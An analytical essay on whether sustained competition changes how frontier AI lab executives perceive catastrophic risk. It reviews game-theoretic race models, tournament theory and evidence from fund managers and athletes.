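# Does Sustained Competitive Pressure Change How Technology Executives Perceive Catastrophic Risk?

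## What competition might change: the estimate of danger, the tolerance for it, or only the choice

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, train the most capable general AI models. They compete for customers, researchers, chips and investors, and several of their leaders say publicly that the technology they are competing to build could end in catastrophe. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) listed loss of control over AI systems among the dangers and wrote that a commercial race can make them worse. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged in an interview around the same time that AI could escape human control. Both men looked to agreement among the companies for a slowdown,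 but their companies kept competing.

Competition could produce this combination of words and conduct in several ways. Years of competition might lead an executive to think the danger is smaller than it once seemed. They might not change that estimate but make the executive more willing to accept the danger, or less interested in anything beyond the next release. Or they might leave the executive's views unchanged but put any company that holds back at too great a disadvantage. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives some support to most of these explanations. It finds a grain of truth in the appeal to incentives, but gives more weight to optimism and to a culture that has grown used to extreme risk. It also suggests that some leaders may not quite believe their own warnings.

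### Estimate, tolerance and horizon

A person's risk estimate is the probability and severity they privately assign to a harm. Strictly speaking, risk perception means only this estimate. Risk tolerance is how much estimated risk a person accepts for a given gain. Time horizon is how far ahead a person looks when weighing consequences. Two executives can agree that a product has a 2 percent chance of doing terrible damage ten years from now and still disagree about launching it, because one has a lower risk tolerance or a longer time horizon.

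Catastrophic risk means a small or uncertain chance of very large harm, much of which falls on people outside the company that causes it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The size of the harm probably matters less to the psychology of executives than who bears it. An executive may weigh only the harm that the company, or the executive personally, would suffer.

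People's estimates of danger and their tolerance for it don't always seem to change together. In an experiment reported in *Perceived Risk Attitudes* (Weber and Milliman, 1997), 24 people invested in six stocks over two sessions, making money in one and losing it in the other. They rated each stock's riskiness from 0 to 100 four times per session. Their choices and their ratings of the same stocks changed considerably between sessions, but 20 of the 24 kept the same attitude to perceived risk. In both sessions, 15 tended to choose the stocks they rated safer, and five tended to choose those they rated riskier. A parallel experiment with commuters choosing trains found the same stability in 87 percent of people. Most participants who seemed to have a new appetite for risk had instead changed their view of which options were risky.

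The samples were small and the stakes mild, so this evidence is limited, and Weber and Milliman say they have not proved that the change in perception caused the change in choice. They do cite earlier work that points the same way, finding that entrepreneurs saw less risk than other managers did but did not like it more. Perception of risk and tolerance for it can even err in opposite directions. According to *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, decision makers forecast too optimistically because they reason from their own plans and neglect the record of similar cases, but they are too cautious about the risks they do recognise. An executive could therefore be too cautious about known dangers and still seriously underestimate how many dangers there are.

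### A rule for going fast

A simple rule puts these quantities in one line. A leader goes fast if

(gain in the chance of winning) × (prize) > (added chance of catastrophe) × (loss as the leader weighs it).

Suppose moving faster raises a lab's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, and winning is worth 100 units. It also raises the chance of a catastrophe by 4 points, and the lab's leader counts a catastrophe as a loss of 500 units. Moving faster therefore has an expected gain of 5 units and an expected loss of 20, so caution is the better choice. Any one of three changes would reverse the decision.

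| | Gain in chance of winning | Prize | Added chance of catastrophe | Loss as weighed | Expected gain against expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 points | 100 | 4 points | 500 | 5 against 20 | Hold back |
| Competition makes speed more decisive | 30 points | 100 | 4 points | 500 | 30 against 20 | Go fast |
| The leader sees less danger | 5 points | 100 | 0.9 points | 500 | 5 against 4.5 | Go fast |
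| The leader minds the danger less | 5 points | 100 | 4 points | 100 | 5 against 4 | Go fast |

An observer outside the company sees the same thing in the last three rows, a lab that speeds up.

The bottom row has two possible causes. The leader may have grown more tolerant of danger, or may care less about anything distant. In this example, impatience would have to be severe to produce the result alone. If the prize comes at once and the catastrophe is five years away, it takes a discount rate of about 38 percent a year to shrink a loss of 500 to 100. At 10 percent, the loss still counts as about 310, and caution is still the better choice, 12.4 against 5. In his September essay, Amodei worries about what a swarm of misaligned AI agents could do within 6 to 12 months, and ordinary discount rates don't matter much over so short a period. A short horizon would need another cause, such as a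 fear that the company will not survive the year.

Smaller changes in all three quantities can also combine to favor speed. If the gain rises to 10 points, the perceived risk falls to 3 percent and the loss falls to 300 points, the gain exceeds the expected loss of 9 points, although none of the three changes would have been enough alone. Real cases may well look like this, in which case no single mechanism would explain the choice.

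The word "added" in the rule matters because leaders who put a number on catastrophe usually give the total, while the decision depends on how much one company's speed adds to it. In an interview quoted in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, for example, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. A leader can think disaster likely and still think that quitting would hardly change the odds, since another lab would build the same thing. A leader can even think the added risk is negative. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company at the front can lower the overall risk compared with a world in which it does not exist. A leader who believes this has nothing to trade off and can be entirely sincere about the danger. The belief may still be false, and someone without a company to run might not have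 formed it so readily.

The left side of the rule also contains beliefs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which concerns rival states more than firms, argues that the upside of racing may be smaller than its supporters think and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, some of the 30 points in the second row may not be real, because the rival speeds up in response. Competition could distort a leader's view of the benefits of speed without changing their view of the danger.

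Economists have long faced the problem of separating beliefs from preferences when they observe only choices. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters had interpreted as a preference for fairness. Manski worked out the best offer for six hypothetical proposers, combining two sets of preferences (one purely selfish, one caring equally about both players) with three beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six offer exactly half, and two of those four are selfish, so the offer alone cannot identify the motive. Manski proposes asking people directly for their subjective probabilities and combining the answers with data on their choices.

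That remedy assumes that people have probabilities to report, and executives may not. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* reviewed studies of managers and concluded that they are "quite insensitive" to estimates of how likely outcomes are, and that their decisions depend heavily on which performance targets hold their attention. According to the Russell Sage Foundation, a later survey of 700 managers by Zur Shapira found that executives build scenarios instead of estimating probabilities. The rule is therefore better for keeping track of competition's possible effects than for describing how executives think. If a rival's launch date becomes the target that everyone watches, a catastrophe whose probability nobody ever estimated may come up less often, and that effect doesn't fit neatly under any of the rule's terms.

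### Why the difference matters

If a leader's estimate has fallen from 4 points to 0.9, the remedy is information that the leader did not produce, such as outside tests, incident records, and forecasts from people with no stake in the company. Once the estimate returns to 4 points, the leader will choose caution again. The same information would not change the decision of a leader who faces the 30-point gain, because that leader's estimate was 4 points all along.

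Better evidence will not help much when executives estimate the danger correctly but the possible loss has come to feel smaller to them. Weber and Milliman recommend information to correct mistaken perceptions, and work on people's emotional responses to change attitudes. For the head of a company, changing incentives seems more practical. Liability, or pay that stays at risk for years, could lead that person to give more weight to the harm when deciding.

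If competition changes only a leader's choice, and not the estimate of danger or the tolerance for it, the leader is in a trap and needs rivals to stop as well. Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* gives the classic example. It starts from a 1969 *Newsweek* report, written after a player suffered a grave head injury, on why professional hockey players still went without helmets. One player, whom EconPort quotes at greater length, called it foolish to play without one but explained, "I don't because the other guys don't." He added that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. He already knew the danger, so a lecture on head injuries would have told him nothing new. The trap was not the only reason players went without helmets, since the same report mentions vanity, fear of ridicule and an honest belief among many players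 that helmets would make them play worse.

The remedies overlap somewhat. In the example, a penalty that raised the felt loss above 750 would hold back even the trapped leader, whatever the rivals did. But a government that mistakes one problem for another can spend years on the wrong remedy, and a lab that publishes excellent risk assessments while speeding up may be a sign of that mistake.

### How near the evidence comes

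Recording an executive's private probability of catastrophe before and after a rival drew close would show whether the executive's estimate of danger had changed, but almost nobody has done this. Manski's method of asking people for probabilities has worked for events such as losing a job, where researchers can later check the answers against what happened. They cannot do that for a catastrophe that has never occurred. For beliefs this vague, Manski suggests asking for a range of probabilities, which would at least record how unsure an executive is.

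Public statements are a poor measure of how executives perceive catastrophic risk, even though they come from the right people and concern the right danger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei proposed a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A warning can be both sincere and useful to the speaker, and no one can tell from the words alone how much of each it is. Statements are best used to date changes in what a leader was willing to say.

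For the question of belief, studies of business executives deserve the most weight because their subjects run real companies and researchers can sometimes compare an executive's own forecasts with results. However, those forecasts concern profits and investments, which, unlike catastrophes, recur often enough for executives to learn from them. Studies of states in arms races deserve the next most weight because the potential harm is catastrophic and archives eventually reveal some of what leaders privately thought. But there are few cases, and they apply to AI only by analogy. On tolerance, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable, but nobody has yet observed this.

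Sport is a more distant comparison. Opponents face each other for years and injuries do happen, but athletes mostly endanger themselves and one another, they see accidents every season, and the data record their behavior far more often than their beliefs.

Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause, but their stakes are small and their games are short. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) matched 338 participants in pairs for a simulated AI race. Each round, a player chose either safe development, which advanced one step, or unsafe development, which advanced one and a half steps, paid more immediately and raised that player's own chance of a setback. Neither the maximum risk, which was 60 or 90 percent, nor participants' measured willingness to take risks made a detectable difference to how often they chose the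 unsafe option. In analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance, the best predictor was the opponent's last move, with players more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to matter, but its effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. The experiment measured choices under risks that the researchers had set, so it cannot show whether racing makes people perceive less danger. The harm also fell on the player who took the risk, whereas in a catastrophe most of it would fall on others.

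Mathematical models are the least direct evidence of how executives perceive risk, since no person's judgement enters them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes three labs that race through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a rule binding all of them. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. The labs in the scenario are fully aware of the hazard throughout and race anyway, so a race by itself is not evidence that anyone's estimate of the danger has fallen.

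## Why firms can race even when their beliefs do not change

A game between two firms is enough to show why labs like those in Gan's scenario race, even when neither firm has a bias, a preference for risk or a short time horizon.

Two firms each choose to be careful or fast. If both are careful, the risk of a catastrophe is 2 percent. One fast firm raises it to 6 percent, and two raise it to 10 percent. The winner takes a prize worth 100. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a fast firm beats a careful one 80 percent of the time. A catastrophe wipes out the prize and costs each firm 500, whichever caused it.

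If both firms are careful, each has a 98 percent chance of reaching an even contest for the prize, an expected gain of 49, and a 2 percent chance of losing 500, an expected loss of 10. Each firm's expected payoff is therefore 39. The same arithmetic gives a firm's payoff in the other three cases.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 39 | −11.2 |
| Firm is fast | 45.2 | −5 |

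Going fast raises a firm's payoff by 6.2, whatever its rival does. So both firms go fast, even though their leaders judge the risk exactly right throughout, and each ends up with −5 instead of the 39 it would get if neither did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and both firms would gain from a rule that bound them equally.

A firm that expects to lose 5 by staying in the industry would do worse by leaving, because it would give up its chance of the prize and still be exposed to the catastrophe. If the rival carried on alone at full speed, with a risk of 6 percent, the firm that left would expect to lose 30. Even if the rival relaxed and brought the risk down to 2 percent, the firm would expect to lose 10, twice its expected loss from staying.

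### How much safety a team gives up

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* anywhere from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, while the losers' precautions make no difference. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

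Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, which Armstrong and colleagues thought was close to the real state of AI research at the time. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. On the other side, the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The two balance at

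*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. A large μ means that skill decides the race and skimping gains little, so safety rises with μ. It falls as teams multiply or come to hate losing more.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

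| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information increases the risk because teams can use it to judge when cutting precautions will help them win. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety level by the size of its lead, so closer races are more dangerous. An exception occurs when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Adding teams then lowers the risk, because only weak teams cut precautions and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner.

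### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom but delays AGI's arrival. When more firms share the same pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, and the risk of doom rises.

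They also find a critical market size. Below it, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, but above it they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe hits firms whether or not they take part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." The firms in the two-firm game stay at −5 for the same reason.

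Racing at a loss requires a leader who counts harm well beyond the company's own losses, because limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested. If the worst outcome in the two-firm game were a bankruptcy with a loss of 100, instead of a catastrophe with a loss of 500, two fast firms would expect to make 35 each. They would expect to make 47 each if both were careful, so racing would still leave them worse off, but not at a loss. The result therefore fits a founder who expects to live through the catastrophe, or die in it, better than it fits a company that cares only about profit.

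The effect of government limits on computing power or other inputs also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on doom risk reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because developers can then work on safety as well as speed. Rationing chips in a market with few firms could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it came. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

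A firm can also try to change the race by credibly committing to more safety and less speed. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, this can lead rivals to slow down too, and everyone may gain. In the two-firm game the same commitment fails, since the rival still prefers to go fast and the firm that committed is left with −11.2. In Gan's model, the effect depends on how large the prize is compared with what each surviving lab keeps anyway. With three labs, a little restraint by one leads the others to slow down if the prize is more than three times that amount, and to speed up if it is less.

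Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public AI project that puts safety first could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more cautious, but only in some environments. Private firms would presumably not worry much about a public project that nobody expected to win.

### Two rivals or many

Polborn (2025), *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had earlier reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology, and the loosest restrictions alone determine the risk. Being more careful than the most reckless rival lowers a player's chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all the players end up equally reckless. Risk is highest with two competitors, provided that no player values the prize above the loss from a catastrophe, because each additional competitor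 makes a slight edge less likely to win while each player's loss from a catastrophe stays the same.

The risk can be high even when the prize is small. Suppose the benefit of winning is a tenth as large as the harm from a catastrophe, and loosening restrictions by 1 percent improves a player's odds against a rival by about a third. Polborn's formula gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe with two players and 32 percent with five, and these are the least dangerous of the stable outcomes. If the same loosening improves the odds by only 3 percent, the chances fall to 6.7 and 4.5 percent.

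In Gan's illustrative scenario, risk rises from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. But this scenario assumes that each lab carries an equal fraction of the industry's hazard, so every new lab shrinks the share that each of the others takes into account. When Gan fixes the hazard per lab instead, individual labs may slow down as the number of labs grows, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five labs. The effect of adding a fourth or fifth lab seems to depend mostly on how the modeller divides resources and hazard among the labs, and nobody has measured that division for frontier labs.

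The models agree more about the effect of a decisive lead. Halving the effect of early arrival on who wins cuts the risk in Gan's three-lab race from 75 to 49 percent. Gan also calculates that a racing lab will accept a month of delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard, the running total of monthly risks, by at least 0.083, while labs under a common rule would accept a cut of 0.0025. Most of the difference, 0.075, comes from the contest for the prize. However, that share is partly built into the model, because Gan assumed how fast the labs race and then fitted the contest to produce that speed.

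### Whether a bigger catastrophe slows the race

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the threat of catastrophe, however large, would not frighten everyone into stopping. In the paper's model, two players each decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I* and, with probability π, gets a safe system worth *V*. Otherwise both players lose *D*. In the winner-takes-all case, the player who waited gets nothing if the system is safe. The leader and the follower therefore face the same expected loss from catastrophe. That loss cancels out when a player compares the two positions, so deploying first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*.

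Suppose the system has a 90 percent chance of being safe, deployment costs 10 and a catastrophe costs 500. Deployment has a positive expected value only if *V* is above 66.7, but a player afraid of coming second will deploy if *V* is above 11.1. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region." Doubling the cost of a catastrophe to 1,000 raises the first threshold to 122.2 but does not change the second, so the region grows.

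This depends on the strong assumption that if one player holds back, the other will deploy at once with the same chance of disaster, so restraint protects nobody. In the two-firm game, the size of the catastrophe does matter, because each firm that goes fast adds 4 points to the risk. If each firm stood to lose more than 655 in a catastrophe, instead of 500, being careful would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

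*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, argues for restraint by comparing a race with a world in which nobody builds the system. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the loss from catastrophe and *q* the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If the other side has paused, building is worth it only when *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If a side thinks the loss from catastrophe would be nine times the value of winning, it should hold back when *q* is above 10 percent, as long as it trusts the other side to do the same.

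In what game theorists call a stag hunt, racing together and pausing together are both stable, but both sides prefer to pause together. The two-firm game becomes a stag hunt if a single fast firm raises the risk to 8 percent instead of 6. Going fast against a careful rival then yields 33.6, worse than the 39 from staying careful, but staying careful against a fast rival yields −21.6, worse than the −5 from going fast too. In this version a credible commitment to caution works, because the rival's best reply is to be careful too. Tan describes a RAND model in which cooperation between two players also becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the model describes the choice before a race begins, when both players can still hold back.

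Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race already in progress and find that restraint is still possible. Two firms can speed up, slow down and respond to each other at any time while safety research advances steadily. The firms care only about profits, which a disaster would end for both. If the hazard is low, they race. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing (slowing down so that safety can keep up) are both stable. If the hazard is high enough, pacing is stable but racing at all times is not. In one intermediate case, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race loses about 1.5 percent of the value of its future profits, so it races. If the rival were more responsive, the leader would do better to pace, even though the danger is the same.

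Information about rivals helps firms sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, although it did harm in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In the Armstrong model, teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a breach by racing, which makes cheating less attractive. If new capabilities stay hidden until release, a firm that cheats has time to build a lead before the other firm notices. At intermediate hazards, a long enough delay in detection makes pacing impossible to sustain.

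### If being first is worth less

Fairly small changes remove the trap in the two-firm game. Being careful becomes the better choice against either kind of rival if the prize falls from 100 to below about 76, or if the runner-up can keep more than 11 of the 100, perhaps because customers switch to a better model that arrives later. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the benefits of racing are smaller than its supporters think. On these figures, they would not have to be much smaller to remove the trap.

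Safety may also help a firm win. In *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' model, one reader objected that teams might need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world. The model excludes this possibility because each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If customers valued reliability enough for a careful firm to beat a fast one 30 percent of the time instead of 20, a firm facing a careful rival would get 39 from being careful and 35.8 from going fast. Being careful would also be the better response to a fast rival.

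However, making every lab safer can make racing more attractive. In Gan's model, when all three labs must use 25 percent of their computing power for safety instead of 5, they also raise the share they use for capability research from 50 percent to 75. The risk still falls, from 75 percent to about 54, but it would fall further if the labs did not race faster.

### Real players and correct beliefs

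In the simulated AI race run by Fernández Domingos and Han, the rules made a small lead extremely valuable. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), the player ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and only a winner can suffer a setback, which wipes out everything that player has earned. In a nine-round race where a player who is unsafe throughout faces a 90 percent risk of a setback, two players who always choose safe development earn 59 each, and two who always choose unsafe development can expect about 7. But a player who makes a single unsafe move against an opponent who is always safe can expect about 99.

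An evolutionary model of this game predicts that the most common strategy will be to start unsafe and then copy the opponent when the maximum risk is 60 percent, and to start safe and then copy when it is 90 percent. Participants did tend to copy their opponents, but they made similar choices at both levels of risk, which does not fit the prediction. This evidence, which is only about conduct, modestly supports models in which firms respond to each other. It also gives reason not to assume that people respond precisely to the odds. Pham and colleagues had language models play the same race and found no common strategy among them. Some of the models could recall the rules but lost track of the game, so they are poor substitutes for executives.

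The theoretical models mostly assume that firms know the true risk and agree about it. Tan relaxes this by letting each player believe that its own system is safer than its rival's, although at least one player must be wrong if both believe this. If a leader puts the chance of safe deployment at 90 percent for their own company and 85 percent for the rival, and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 500, the 5-point difference gives that leader an extra expected benefit of 25 from going first. This benefit grows with the severity of the catastrophe.

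A leader who races only because rivals do should welcome an enforceable rule that binds them all. Bueno de Mesquita similarly told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because it eases the pressure to cut safety. Support for such a rule therefore doesn't prove public spirit. Opposition would be more informative about a leader's motives, although a leader might also object because the rule is badly designed or because the company expects to win.

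Incentives and beliefs can also combine to make a firm race. Suppose the prize in the two-firm game is 70, so that a leader who sees the risks correctly is careful. If the leader comes to believe that each fast firm adds 3 points of risk instead of 4, going fast looks better than being careful, whether the rival is fast or careful. When the prize is 100, the same mistake doesn't change the leader's choice, because the leader would go fast anyway.

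## Rewards for rank and the incentive to gamble

A firm in the two-firm game goes fast because speed improves its odds of winning. Economists also study contests that reward rank rather than absolute performance, which they call tournaments. A competitor in a tournament may take a gamble that doesn't improve its average result, or even worsens it. The race among frontier labs is only partly a tournament, since a lab in third place can still sell its models. Tournament theory fits the race better when the first lab to reach a new capability stands to take more from the others.

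### Effort, luck and the prize

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, asked why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though their skills do not. They argued that the president's salary is a prize, and that it is worth its cost because everyone who hopes to win it works harder.

In their model, two workers compete and each produces an output of

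*q* = μ + ε,

where μ is the part the worker controls through effort and ε is luck, which averages zero. The worker with the higher output gets *W*<sub>1</sub> and the other gets *W*<sub>2</sub>, however narrow or wide the margin. Between equal workers, a little more effort changes the result only if luck has left them nearly tied. If *g*(0) stands for how likely near ties are, each worker adds effort until

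marginal cost of effort = (*W*<sub>1</sub> − *W*<sub>2</sub>) × *g*(0).

The gap between the prizes therefore affects how hard contestants work, while the overall level of the prizes affects only whether they enter. If luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (a measure of how widely results spread), *g*(0) is 1/(2σ√π). With a prize gap of 100, one more unit of effort is worth about 28 when σ is 1 and about 14 when σ is 2.

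Workers in Lazear and Rosen's model cannot choose σ. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, let them choose both the average and the spread of their results, and found a single equilibrium with excessive risk and little effort. As the figures of 28 and 14 suggest, effort matters less to who wins when both contestants gamble heavily, so both can ease off, and equal contestants still each win half the time. Hvide also found that a contest could sustain low risk and high effort by giving the top prize to the most moderate output instead of the highest, though markets don't usually award prizes this way.

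### One unit behind

Hvide's result holds even when no contestant is behind. The incentive to gamble is easier to see, and stronger, for a contestant who has fallen behind.

Suppose a contestant trails by one unit with one round left, the leader's score is final, and the contestant's result in the last round is normally distributed around zero. The chance of making up the unit is 16 percent if the standard deviation is 1, 31 percent if it is 2, and 40 percent if it is 4. A leader with a one-unit lead and a round left to play against a fixed score has the opposite incentive, because the chance of losing the lead rises from 16 percent at a standard deviation of 1 to 31 percent at 2. The same person, with the same beliefs and attitude to risk, would therefore gamble when behind and play safe when ahead.

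Second place earns the same prize whether the contestant loses narrowly or collapses, so a contestant who cares only about the prize has no reason to consider the last column of this table.

| Trailing contestant's choice | Average result | Standard deviation | Chance of catching up | Chance of falling three units or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 1 | 16% | 0.1% |
| Bold | 0 | 2 | 31% | 7% |
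| Reckless | −0.5 | 4 | 35% | 27% |

The contestant prefers the reckless choice even though it loses half a unit on average. Moving from cautious to bold roughly doubles the chance of catching up, but it makes a three-unit fall about 50 times as likely and a four-unit fall about 700 times as likely. With a normal distribution, widening the spread increases the probability of worse, rarer outcomes by a larger factor, so a gamble for rank that looks modest can add a lot of catastrophic risk.

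A contestant who bears the harm from a fall may choose differently. If winning is worth 100, moving from cautious to bold brings an expected gain of 15 and adds about 6.5 percentage points to the chance of a three-unit fall. The move is worthwhile unless the contestant would lose more than about 229 in a fall. If a fall does 2,000 units of harm but the contestant bears only a twentieth of it, the contestant's expected loss is 6.5. That is less than the gain of 15, so the contestant goes ahead, although the expected harm to everyone is 131. The total gain to everyone may be zero, because the contest only decides who gets the prize.

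Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022), in *Competition and Risk-Taking*, cite Baron and Kreps's distinction between "guardian" jobs, in which bad performance is disastrous and good performance is only slightly better than average, and "star" jobs, in which failure does little harm and success is extremely valuable. They conclude that managers should not give people in guardian jobs bonuses or promotions for beating their colleagues, and should even withhold news of who is ahead. The head of a frontier lab arguably has both kinds of job at once, but the market rewards only great success and not the prevention of disasters.

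The trailing contestant faces this problem even if they know the 7 percent danger exactly, have no taste for risk, and feel nothing about the particular rival in front.

### When leaders play safe

Mutual fund managers compete in an annual tournament, because investors pour money into the funds with the best returns of the calendar year. A manager in the middle of the rankings has little to lose from a bad second half and a lot to gain from a very good one. In 1996, Brown, Harlow and Starks found that funds trailing at mid-year then took more risk than the leaders did, and concluded that their managers were gambling to catch up.

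*Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) argues that a gap in risk between trailing and leading funds can open because the leaders reduce their risk, even if the trailing funds don't increase theirs. In its model, every fund takes the maximum risk at the start because an early lead is valuable. In the last period, the trailing funds stay at the maximum, while the leader drops to the minimum if its lead is big enough.

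A leader with only one rival does better by not gambling, however small the lead. If the leader is one unit ahead of a rival who gambles with a standard deviation of 2, the leader wins 69 percent of the time without gambling and 64 percent of the time by gambling with the same standard deviation. With two such rivals, the leader's chances are 47.8 percent without gambling and 48.3 percent with it. Gambling is then slightly better because one of the two rivals may well get lucky and pass a leader who doesn't gamble. If the leader is two units ahead of both, not gambling is better again, with a 71 percent chance of winning compared with 63 percent.

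Chen and colleagues tested the model on daily returns from 1999 to 2022. Funds in the top fifth at the end of June reduced their annualised volatility by 0.421 percent relative to funds in the middle. A fund 10 percent ahead of the cut-off for the top fifth reduced it by 6.31 percent, and leading funds reduced it more when less of the year remained. These results fit the model, but trailing funds also reduced their volatility, by 0.337 percent, which neither the model nor the older account predicts. Chen and colleagues suggest that managers at the bottom fear being fired. If so, the penalty for finishing very badly was enough to cancel the incentive to gamble, as a penalty of more than 229 does for the trailing contestant.

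This dispute matters for frontier labs because it bears on whether the leading lab has reason to be careful. In the model of Chen and colleagues, a leader plays safe only when its lead is large and the end of the contest is near, and the lead it needs grows with the number of rivals. AI development has no agreed end date, so it looks more like the model's opening period, when everyone takes the maximum risk. A lab with a comfortable lead would also gain from anything that made its rivals' results less variable, including a slowdown that everyone followed. Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was ahead, which is as consistent with an incentive to protect a lead as with sincere alarm.

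### Athletes who announce their gambles

Fund researchers infer risk from returns, which also depend on luck. Weightlifters declare each weight before they try to lift it, so researchers can observe the risk separately from the result. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) covers 41,550 attempts by 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Announcing a heavier weight is riskier because it widens the gap between the results of success and failure.

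Athletes announced the least ambitious weights when they were in first place. Announcements rose by 1.8 kilograms from first to sixth place, half the usual increase from one attempt to the next. Announcements then declined for lower ranks, and beyond seventeenth place they did not differ significantly from the leader's.

The calculation for a trailing contestant shows the same pattern if gambling has some downside. Raising the standard deviation from 1 to 2 adds 15 percentage points to the chance of catching up for someone one unit behind, 6.5 points for someone three units behind and only 0.6 for someone five units behind. The pressure to gamble is therefore strongest for competitors who are behind but close enough to catch up. In AI, that would point to the second or third lab more than to a distant follower, provided the follower cannot buy its way back into contention.

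Genakos and Pagliero also found that athletes were less likely to lift a given weight when they were in first place than when they ranked lower. In sixth place, they were at least 10 percent more likely to succeed than in first place. Leaders chose safer lifts and then did worse at them, perhaps because of the pressure.

Biathlon, which combines cross-country skiing with rifle shooting, comes closer to the structure of a catastrophe. An athlete who skis hard just before the shooting range gains time at once but arrives less steady and misses more targets, and each miss brings a penalty. Gürtler and colleagues model this as a choice of working speed. In their model, the extra mistakes from working faster offset the immediate gain on average, so speed changes only how much risk a contestant takes. The model predicts that contestants will work faster when they are closer together and when there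 are more of them.

Gürtler and colleagues tested the prediction on the stretch of course before the fourth and last round of shooting. Athletes skied it faster when more opponents were within a short time of them, and when the nearest opponents in front and behind were closer. The researchers also surveyed the athletes about their attitudes to risk. Those who liked risk more skied faster, but accounting for these attitudes did not change the effect of crowding, so the effect is not explained by risk-seeking athletes skiing close together.

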